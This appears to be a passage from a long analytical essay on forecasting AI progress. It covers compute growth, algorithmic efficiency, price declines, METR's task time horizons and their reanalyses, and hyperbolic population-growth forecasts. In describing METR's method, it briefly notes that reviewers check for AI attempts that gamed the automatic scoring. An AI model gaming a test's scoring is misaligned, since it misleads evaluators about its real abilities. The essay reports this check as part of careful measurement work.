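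These limits haven't yet stopped the leading laboratories. The 2025 estimate assumed that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing 2.2-fold a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that spending on compute was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Epoch AI also calculates that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The timing of a slowdown is therefore much less certain than the reasons to expect one.

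The uncertainty is large even over four years. Training compute would increase 625-fold if it kept growing fivefold a year, but only 39-fold if it grew as fast as chip supply does now. A forecast that uses the higher rate should state that it depends on continued growth in investment and on laboratories continuing to take a larger share of the chips.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance, so a new method is twice as efficient as an old one if it reaches the same loss or test score with half the compute. Laboratories rarely retrain old models to check, so most estimates come from comparing the published results of models that differ in many ways.

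In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analyzed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known size, training data and loss on standard texts. They extended the Chinchilla study's loss formula by assuming that better methods make each parameter and each token of training data count for more every year. If effective parameters and effective data each double every 16 months, for example, effective compute doubles every 8 months, because it is proportional to their product.

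"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly five to 14 months. Halving every eight months would reduce the compute needed about 33,000-fold over ten years. The reduction would be about 380-fold with a 14-month halving time and 17 million-fold with a five-month one.

Even that interval was too narrow. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the study's lead author, kept the central estimate of threefold a year but used updated data to calculate an interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Ho also describes a serious objection from Parker Whitfill, that the study assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. If the laboratories with the most compute also had better methods, this assumption could bias the estimate, and the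 true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

Another approach is to find the models that reach a given score with the least compute and measure how fast that minimum falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did this at many scores. A weighted mean of the results was a 60-fold improvement a year, but the median was only 16-fold. Comparing a single pair of models can give an absurd rate. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly improvement to a year gives 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

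Counting the training that follows text prediction, Ho's own guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. Compounded over three years, that interval runs from eightfold to 125,000-fold.

### Why one doubling time can mislead

A single doubling time suggests that researchers keep finding improvements that raise every model's efficiency by the same factor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models and changing one component at a time. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Combining the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain over an older design, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

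They then compared transformers with that older design, the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss to 29-fold at a lower one, which takes more compute to reach.

The gains studied came to a factor of 3,360 when extrapolated to the compute of 2023 models. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla advice on balancing model size and data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, the two make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

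A hypothetical example shows the effect on a doubling time. Suppose that a new method needs a tenth of the compute at today's scale, and that its advantage grows in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.3. A laboratory adopts the method, increases its compute fivefold each year and finds no further improvements.

| Year | Compute | Gain over the old method | Gain over the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
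| 0 | 1 | 10-fold | none |
| 1 | 5 | 16-fold | none |
| 2 | 25 | 26-fold | none |
| 3 | 125 | 43-fold | none |

Efficiency doubles about every 17 months when measured against the old method, but doesn't improve when measured against the new one. A laboratory that kept its compute constant would stay at a tenfold gain. The doubling time therefore depends on which method is the baseline and how fast compute grows.

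Ho and colleagues could hardly have detected this with their data. They tried versions of their formula in which the benefit of scale changed over time, and these predicted held-out results about as well as the version they chose (R² of 0.88 to 0.91, compared with 0.91).

Gundlach and colleagues also extrapolate far beyond their experiments. Their models had at most 29 million parameters, and Ho notes that the experiments used no more than about 10¹⁸ operations, while the conclusions extend to 10²³. The transformer's growing advantage might shrink or level off between those scales. The experiments also left out most improvements in training data.

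Ho thinks better data may explain much of the progress. One technique, distillation, trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation can therefore greatly reduce the compute needed to catch up with the best models without reducing the compute needed to surpass them by as much.

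Scale can't explain all AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into later training on a smaller model. A forecaster should allow for both gains from better data, which might continue if compute stopped growing, and gains that depend on scale, which would not.

### The price of a given ability

To track the price users pay to run a model, researchers choose a benchmark and a score, find the cheapest model that reaches that score at each date, and fit an exponential to the prices. In a 2025 analysis led by Ben Cottier, Epoch AI found that the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score. The price therefore halves every 3.8 months at the slowest rate and about every five weeks at the fastest.

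The rate varies so much partly because a small change in the milestone can let a much cheaper model qualify. The models in this table are invented.

| Model | Date | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Start | 62% | $30 |
| B | A year later | 65% | $6 |
| C | A year later | 60% | $1 |
| D | A year later | 55% | $0.10 |

For a score of 62%, B replaces A as the cheapest model and the price falls 5-fold. In the same market and the same year, the price falls 30-fold for a score of 60% and 300-fold for 55%. If D's developers had trained it on the test questions, a careful researcher would exclude D, and the price for 55% would also fall 30-fold.

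The price per token can also fall faster than the price of a finished task. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a new model uses five times as many to solve a problem, the price of the task only halves. The newest abilities can also be very expensive, even when the price of last year's has fallen steeply. *The Price of Progress* (2025) notes that running a benchmark with the best available model can cost thousands of dollars.

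In 2024, Xiao and colleagues proposed the densing law, which describes how well models perform for their size. They define a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its scores, divided by its actual parameter count. A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 16 billion has a density of 4. They found that the highest density among openly available models doubled about every three months, which is an increase of about 16-fold a year. Smaller models cost less to run, so rising density is one reason prices fall. But density is based on benchmark scores, so it rises when developers tune small models to the tests or distil them from larger ones.

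Prices also depend on competition and chip supply, which can push them up. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly cost of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% that year because of strong demand.

*The Price of Progress*, another paper by Gundlach and colleagues, tries to isolate how much of the price decline comes from better algorithms. It uses only models that anyone can download and run, to reduce the effect of sellers cutting their profit margins, and then divides out the fall in hardware prices. This leaves a decline of about threefold a year, according to the 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

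That rate agrees with the threefold rate found by Ho and colleagues, but the agreement only weakly supports either figure, because the first concerns the cost of running models and the second concerns the compute used to train them. The two rates can differ because a smaller model trained for longer can cost less to run without needing less compute to train.

### Counting the same progress twice

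The trends in compute, efficiency and price each contain parts of the others, so multiplying them all together to estimate how much more AI a fixed budget will buy counts some gains more than once.

| Trend | Growth or saving per year | What it already includes |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5-fold | Higher spending, better chips, longer training |
| Training efficiency | About 3-fold, with an interval of 1.5 to 64 | Better methods and data, and some benefits of greater compute |
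| Price of a fixed ability | 9-fold to 900-fold | Cheaper chips, more efficient models, lower profit margins |

The first mistake is to multiply the growth of training compute by the improvement in chips, which that growth already includes. Spending on training grows about 3.5-fold a year, and chips become 1.49 times more cost-effective each year. Together these give 5.2-fold growth in compute, close to the measured fivefold. Multiplying fivefold growth by 1.49 again gives 7.5-fold, which makes the forecast more than seven times too high after five years.

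Forecasters can make a similar mistake with prices. If models need a third as many operations each year as the year before, and the price of each operation falls 1.49-fold a year, the price of a fixed ability falls about 4.5-fold a year, assuming that profit margins stay the same. A forecaster who multiplies this fall by the gains in efficiency and hardware counts those gains twice and gets a 20-fold annual fall. Over three years, this error turns a fall of about 90-fold into one of about 8,000-fold.

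Training compute can validly be multiplied by training efficiency to give effective compute. With compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. But the two rates may not be independent. In the invented example above, fivefold growth in compute raised efficiency 1.6-fold a year without any new discovery. If the same effect accounts for part of the threefold gain, new discoveries account for the remaining factor of about 1.85.

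Suppose compute growth slows to twofold a year. The part of the efficiency gain that comes from scale drops to about 1.23-fold a year, so total efficiency improves 2.3-fold instead of threefold. Effective compute then grows 4.6-fold a year, but a forecaster who treated the two trends as independent would expect sixfold growth. After five years, that forecast would be about four times too high. If compute growth sped up instead, the same assumption would make the forecast too low.

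## The trend in how long a task AI can finish

A forecast of effective compute does not tell us what AI systems will be able to do. The best-known growth law for AI ability measures tasks by how long they take people. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, reported in March 2025 that the length of software task the best AI could finish had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months, and then at 3.6 months.

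Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recount that the *New York Times* compared METR's chart of this trend to Moore's law, and that the chart helped prompt calls to slow AI development. They also point out that, while anyone can count the transistors on a chip, the quantity on METR's chart is a statistical estimate that depends on the choice of method.

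### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation estimates it:

1. Skilled contractors attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours.
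2. The AI attempts each task several times, and an automatic scorer marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check for attempts that gamed the scoring.
3. For each AI, METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the time horizon.
4. METR plots the logarithms of the leading AIs' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

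The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and range from about a second to less than 30 hours.

Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, gives the formula for the third step in a March 2026 research note for METR:

p = σ(β·(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the AI's time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is again an S-curve from 0 to 1. The table uses h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which are close to the values for Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in early 2026.

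| Time a person needs | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

An AI with a 12-hour horizon would therefore still fail almost one in five one-hour tasks. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of length h·(1/4)^(1/β), or about 1.2 hours.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often take it to be the time an AI can work on its own. When an AI can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. A horizon of two hours also doesn't mean even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but METR found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

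### From seven months to 3.6

The headline rate has roughly doubled since March 2025. The table shows what the main estimates imply if growth continues for three years.

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold | 35-fold |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold | 60-fold |
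| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 up to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold | 280-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | Mostly recent models | about 4 months | 8-fold | 512-fold |
| METR, November 2026 | Recent models, longer tasks | 3.6 months | 10-fold | about 1,000-fold |

Much of the change comes from the choice of period. METR had already noted in its first report that growth might have sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months, but *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the 2026 revision, points out that only six data points supported this. The yearly rates are from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* by Greenblatt (2025), who judged that progress in 2025 was only somewhat faster than before.

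METR also changed the tasks. Most of those in the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The January revision, Time Horizon 1.1, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

The November 2026 figure comes from a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

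The drop in doubling time from four months to 3.6 is too small to show that growth is accelerating. A reanalysis of the January data put the doubling time at 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. Over three years, that uncertainty alone means growth could be anywhere from about 130-fold to 850-fold.

Some articles already misstate the law's history. Both Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attribute the four-month doubling time to METR's original chart, which showed seven months. A reader of either article would conclude that the trend had barely changed.

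Comparing two models is a poor way to check the doubling rate, because the result depends on which pair is chosen. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes in April 2025, and GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August, a rate of one doubling every six and a half months. Opus 4.6 appeared two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and raised the horizon from about five hours to about 12, a rate of one doubling every two months.

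### Running out of long tasks

To estimate the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the AI often fails. By 2026 the best AIs were passing most of the tasks in METR's suite, so small changes in the data could shift the fitted curve a lot.

METR calculates its 95% intervals by redrawing the task families, tasks and attempts at random many times and refitting the curve each time. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of four months, the top of that range is more than a year of progress beyond the bottom. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

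Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and METR put its horizon even higher, at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite were that long, and METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

The lengths of the longest tasks are also the least certain. METR had no usable human completion time for 29% of the tasks in its suite, so it used an expert's estimate. Measured times are scarcest for the longest tasks, and a statistician working with METR estimated in early 2026 that only about five of the 30 longest had one. Barry found that 80% of the expert estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Because the estimates are noisy, the tasks listed as longest probably include many whose lengths were overestimated, which inflates the time horizons of AIs that complete them.

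### How much the level depends on the analysis

Barry tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, later focused on human completion times. Their main results for 50% horizons are below.

| Change to the analysis | Source | Effect on recent 50% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a mistake in METR's fitting program | Barry | Down by up to 20% |
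| Use a different success curve | Barry | Down by up to 35% |
| Treat no task as longer than eight hours | Barry | Down by 10–15% |
| Correct for noise in the task lengths | Barry | Down by about 30%, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |
| Use only unpublished tasks | Barry | Down by 40% for Opus 4.6, little change for most others |
| Take account of failed human attempts | ErnestScribbler | Up by 28–47% |
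| Assume the human times are all too long or too short by the typical gap between people | ErnestScribbler | Down or up by a factor of 2.3 |

METR corrected the mistake in March 2026. The program had included a penalty for steep curves, which made every curve too shallow. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty led to overstated horizons for the strongest AIs.

Failures on easy tasks have the same effect. Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, but the fitted horizon fell from 12 hours to nine because the curve no longer had to flatten to fit a few odd failures on short tasks.

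A handful of results can change a horizon estimate substantially. Without the published tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from RE-Bench, a set of five research-engineering tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Training on the published tasks could have caused such a jump, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Barry suspects that the suite is too small for a precise estimate, and thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than any choice of method.

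Most of Barry's corrections lower the horizons, but counting failed human attempts raises them. If a contractor gives up after six hours, this suggests the task takes longer than six hours, but METR's average ignores the attempt. METR left such attempts out because contractors often failed for irrelevant reasons. The corrections therefore don't show whether the headline numbers are too high or too low overall.

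There is even less agreement about the 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, calculated that METR's figures were about ten times too high, because some tasks are much harder for AI than others of the same length. For what was then the newest model, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes and Moss's was about five minutes. In reply, the METR statistician described a similar model, fitted to closely related data, whose 80% horizons were about twice as high as METR's and so roughly twenty times as high as Moss's. One likely reason for the gap is that Moss treated errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty.

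### Why the doubling time is steadier

ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number shifts the line on METR's chart up or down without changing its slope. Even a 2.3-fold error is only 1.2 doublings, so if horizons double every four months, it moves the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about five months.

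The trend's long history also limits how much an error in one model's time horizon changes the estimated growth rate. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote METR's original paper, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that it hardly matters whether GPT-2, the earliest model, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds. Even if a forecaster uses only GPT-2 (February 2019) and o3 (April 2025), the first value gives a doubling time of 5.5 months and the second gives 6.8, so a sixfold difference in GPT-2's horizon changes the growth rate by about a fifth.

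The recent rate is more sensitive to measurement error because it covers fewer doublings. Between o3 and Opus 4.6, about ten months apart, the central estimates give a doubling time of 3.4 months. Replacing the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 with the two ends of its interval gives a range of 1.8 to 5.6 months. This range somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty, since METR fits its line to more than two models and the errors for different AIs tend to be correlated. Even so, the newer rates are less certain than the well-measured seven-month rate, though they are more relevant because that rate is out of date.

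Errors in METR's estimates of task length would distort the measured growth rate if they were proportionally larger for longer tasks. Suppose measured horizons rise from one hour to 16 hours in 16 months, doubling every four months. If every task is really half as long as METR estimates, the true rise is from half an hour to eight hours, and the doubling time is still four months. If only the long tasks are half as long, the true rise is from one hour to eight, and the doubling time is 5.3 months.

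Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that this could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025, since most of the longer tasks had no measured human times. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger contractors, which would make the measured times too short and true growth faster than it looks. The published data can't rule this out.

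These checks also share most of their evidence. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 tasks that appear in both of METR's public data releases, so the second release is not an independent replication of the first. The doubling time changes little across different treatments of METR's tasks, but a separate team that wrote its own tasks might find a different rate.

### Whether equal jumps mean equal progress

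On METR's chart, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much space as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two rises represent similar progress. They estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AIs, then examined how difficulty changed with the time humans take, without assuming a straight-line relation.

Over most of the scale, tasks that took people longer were fairly steadily harder for AI, but difficulty was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A small improvement could therefore move an AI's horizon across that range, while going from 30 minutes to five hours required much more improvement. The new method changed horizons between 2 and 15 minutes the most, moving some of them outside METR's 95% intervals. It also predicted success on held-out task families better than the straight-line version did.

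This finding makes any single jump harder to interpret, especially for models from the time of GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes. It has little effect on the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and when they plotted a direct estimate of each AI's ability, suitably rescaled, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. The leading AIs have also moved well past the flat stretch. But there could be another flat or steep stretch among tasks longer than 30 hours, for which there were no data, and a straight-line method would not reveal it.

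Ge and colleagues, whose S-curve is discussed below, mention work by Sinha and colleagues that offers one explanation for why horizons grow, which is that small gains in accuracy on single steps compound. If an AI gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of completing 138, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

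That account can be only part of the explanation, since an AI often fails because it can't do that particular task at all. If AIs mostly failed through random errors, repeated attempts at a task would often have different outcomes. Nguyen and Fithian found that all attempts had the same outcome for 83% of the pairs of AI and task. Independent attempts would have agreed for only about 60%. A constant error rate would also make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, but the curve for Opus 4.6 puts it at about a tenth.

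*Within-task hazards of AI agents* found no evidence that the risk of failure declines as an AI gets further into a task. However, its test assumes that the start of a long task behaves like a short task, which failed to hold in a controlled experiment. Without an established mechanism, forecasters can't say exactly what has to continue for horizons to keep doubling.

### Curves that agree on the past

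METR fits an exponential because it matched the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. Moss compared the exponential with three other curves on the January 2026 data, using a statistical model that estimated the AIs' abilities and the tasks' difficulty together. All four curves fitted about equally well. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals.

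| Path of the time horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Logarithm of the horizon follows a quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Logarithm of the horizon follows a power of time | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
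| Ability levels off | almost never | almost never |

The three growing curves reach the nearer target within ten months of each other, but their dates for the further target are more than two and a half years apart, and the fourth curve never reaches it. Moss's intervals are too narrow because they include the uncertainty within each curve but not the uncertainty about which curve to use, and because they are calculated as if the human times were exact.

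Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The data did not move the estimated date from where Moss's starting assumptions had put it. The timing in forecasts where the doubling time keeps shrinking therefore has to come from somewhere other than METR's data.

Kwa pointed out that METR had data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and expected an exponential or a slightly faster curve to fit the longer history best. Moss then added the older models, and the four curves still fitted about equally well. None of them closely matched the bend in the data at about the time growth sped up.

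### The S-curve with a turning point in June 2025

Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's earlier data. Its turning point fell on 6 June 2025, which implied that growth was already slowing. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledged that this comparison was unfair, because they had minimised errors in the horizons themselves, while METR had minimised errors in the logarithms. Their method gives most weight to the recent models with long horizons, so a curve that follows those few points closely will have the lower error.

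An S-curve is at half its ceiling at the turning point, so doubling the horizon around June 2025 gives an estimate of where this one would level off. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. These suggest a horizon of about 1 hour 43 minutes in early June, which implies a ceiling of about 3.4 hours.

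| AI | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1.8 to 20.4 hours | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, unpublished tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | – | 2.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours or more | 8.5 to 55 hours | at least 4.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week (40 hours) | – | about 12 |

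The result for Opus 4.5 was inconclusive, because its interval included the curve's ceiling of 3.4 hours. The results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were decisive, because even the lower end of each interval is well above that ceiling. None of the corrections in Barry's note is large enough to reconcile the curve with these results. The best-fitting curve failed almost at once, much as the square law did for Facebook's revenue after 2013.

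METR's original exponential was also too low. If GPT-5's horizon had grown for fifteen months, it would have reached about ten hours with a seven-month doubling time and about 31 hours with a four-month one. The figure for November 2026 was about 40 hours. The S-curve was therefore too low by a factor of 12 and the seven-month exponential by a factor of four, although the newer task suite makes both comparisons approximate.

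Ge and colleagues proposed a second model, in which the horizon is the product of two S-curves. One represents the basic ability of language models and the other their reasoning, which developers improve through further training. They placed the turning points in November 2024 and June 2026. This model matched METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. METR's November update showed no such slowdown, but a few months is a short time in which to test the model.

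Their more general argument doesn't depend on either fit. They prove that a series of S-curves multiplied together can look like continuous exponential growth while each new technique takes over from the last, and then flatten when new techniques stop arriving. If AI has progressed this way, the trend will continue only while researchers keep finding improvements as large as reasoning. *METR Time Horizons* also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on compute. The horizon data give little warning of a slowdown before it starts.

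### Which tasks the trend covers

Kwa still stands by METR's main result, that horizons on software and research tasks have grown exponentially, at a rate the data can roughly establish. None of the reanalyses contradicts this, and the later measurements were above the original trend. Rapid growth on software tasks that a computer can check is therefore as well supported as almost any trend in AI ability. Kwa gives much less weight to the horizon of any particular model. For Opus 4.5, he wrote that he had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

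Horizon lengths vary even more between kinds of work. METR found horizons in mathematics similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks where an AI operates a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. That gap is five to seven doublings, or about two years of progress at the four-month rate. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, so these abilities may follow the same path with a delay.

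In some fields, the time a task takes a human is not a useful measure of its difficulty for AI. METR found only a weak relation between human time and AI success on tasks that involved understanding video. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether an AI could do it, although price should roughly reflect the hours of work. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. It found the resulting time horizons useful for ranking models, but not universal constants, because they depend on the choice of people, puzzles and attempts.

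METR's suite also favours work that suits AI. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while employees often rely on knowledge of earlier conversations or a project's code. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire. Developers can also use any automatically checked task for reinforcement learning, which Kwa concedes makes it hard to write checkable tasks that don't overestimate performance on real work.

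The November 2026 update tested some work that is harder to check. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tests, but AI would need this sort of judgement to direct research. Naam (2026) also argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons measured on actual work inside AI companies are far shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart.

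Very long horizons are also hard to define. Most projects that take people months involve other people, but none of the tasks in METR's suite required the AI to work with a person over several exchanges. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or would have to do the whole job alone. METR's data can't settle this, so anyone who forecasts that AI will reach a three-year horizon by some date needs to specify which of the two they mean.

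## Forecasts in which growth keeps speeding up

METR's trend is exponential, but some of the most dramatic AI forecasts assume hyperbolic growth or something like it, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. The best-known such forecast was about world population, and its final date passed in November 2026.

### The population "doomsday"

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this formula to them:

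N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The formula gives an infinite population at t = 2026.87, in mid-November 2026. Heinz von Foerster and his coauthors chose Friday the 13th of that month, his birthday. The date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, and the formula was typically off by about 7% on the 24 population estimates.

They also proposed a mechanism. In many species, crowding slows growth, which leads to a logistic curve. But because people can communicate and cooperate, a larger population might make each person safer and more productive, so the growth rate would rise with the population. With an exponent so close to 1, the population doubles in about half the time left before the final date, which in 1958 meant about 35 years.

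The table compares the formula's mid-year values with the actual population, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 2011 | 12 | 7 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.8 |
| 2022 | 42 | 8 |

The formula's estimates of world population stayed within about 13% of the true figure for four decades, a longer test on new data than any AI growth law has had. In 1987 Umpleby published an update called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, but the growth rate had already peaked at about 2.1% a year in the late 1960s. It averaged 1.5% between 1987 and 1999, while the formula implied a rise from 2.5% to 3.6%. Anyone who checked the growth rate as well as the total could have predicted the formula's failure decades before its totals diverged from the real ones.

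The mechanism has stopped working. For most of history, a more productive society could feed more children. But in the last century or so, according to the research funder Open Philanthropy, women in most of the world have had fewer children even as living standards rose.

Time reported that von Foerster did not really believe that population would become infinite. The 1960 paper made its forecast conditional on population growing as it had for two thousand years, and it called for smaller families. It also claimed to extrapolate only 4% beyond the data, because the 69 years it projected ahead are about 4% of 1,958 years. That percentage is misleading because the fitted curve doubles about five times between the first estimate and the last, and would have to double six more times by one year before the final date.

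### Fitting the date of infinity

Later researchers fitted similar curves to other periods and to economic output. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, used modern population estimates going back to 10,000 BCE. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, studied population and output. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fitted world output from the year 1 to 1973.

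| Data | Year in which the curve reaches infinity |
|---|---|
| Population to 1958 (von Foerster and colleagues) | 2026, give or take 5.5 years |
| Population before 1700 (Yakovenko) | 3130 |
| Population from 1700 to 2000 (Yakovenko) | 2030 |
| Population and output (Johansen and Sornette) | 2052, give or take 10 years |
| Output to 1973 (*A Compact Mathematical Model*) | 2005 |

The last curve already gives world output of about $560 trillion for 2000, some 34 times its value for 1973.

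Even a single dataset can fit several dates, because a change in the exponent can compensate for a change in the date. Yakovenko recounts that Johansen and Sornette fitted population data up to 2000 with curves that become infinite in 2030, 2040 and 2050. The best-fitting exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, all close enough to 1 to be consistent with a simple hyperbola given the scatter in the data. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an adjustable version of the 1960 formula, points out that a date near 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well.

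Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that Elizabeth I, using their formula and the population evidence of the time, could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years. In Yakovenko's fit, the data before 1700 point to a date more than a thousand years later. Growth changed pace around 1693, and a curve fitted to earlier data could not have reflected that change. Yakovenko attributes it to the start of the Industrial Revolution and the use of fossil fuels.

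The hyperbola's failure doesn't show what population will do next, either. Yakovenko rounds off the curve so that population peaks in 2030 at 8.23 billion, only 2% above its 2023 level. The United Nations projects a peak above 10 billion in the 2080s.

### The same curve in economics

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave the population mechanism an economic form. More people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and in a poor society higher output supports more people. Later work often writes the growth rate of output Y as

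growth rate = a·Y^B

where a and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the previous one, and output reaches infinity after a finite time. With B = 1, the value in Kremer's theory, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and all the doublings together take only twice as long as the first.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) estimates B at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE. At that value, each doubling takes 68% as long as the last, and output becomes infinite after 3.2 times the length of the first doubling. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Roodman's model gives a 50% chance that world output will be growing at least 30% a year by 2043, which would double it about every two and a half years.

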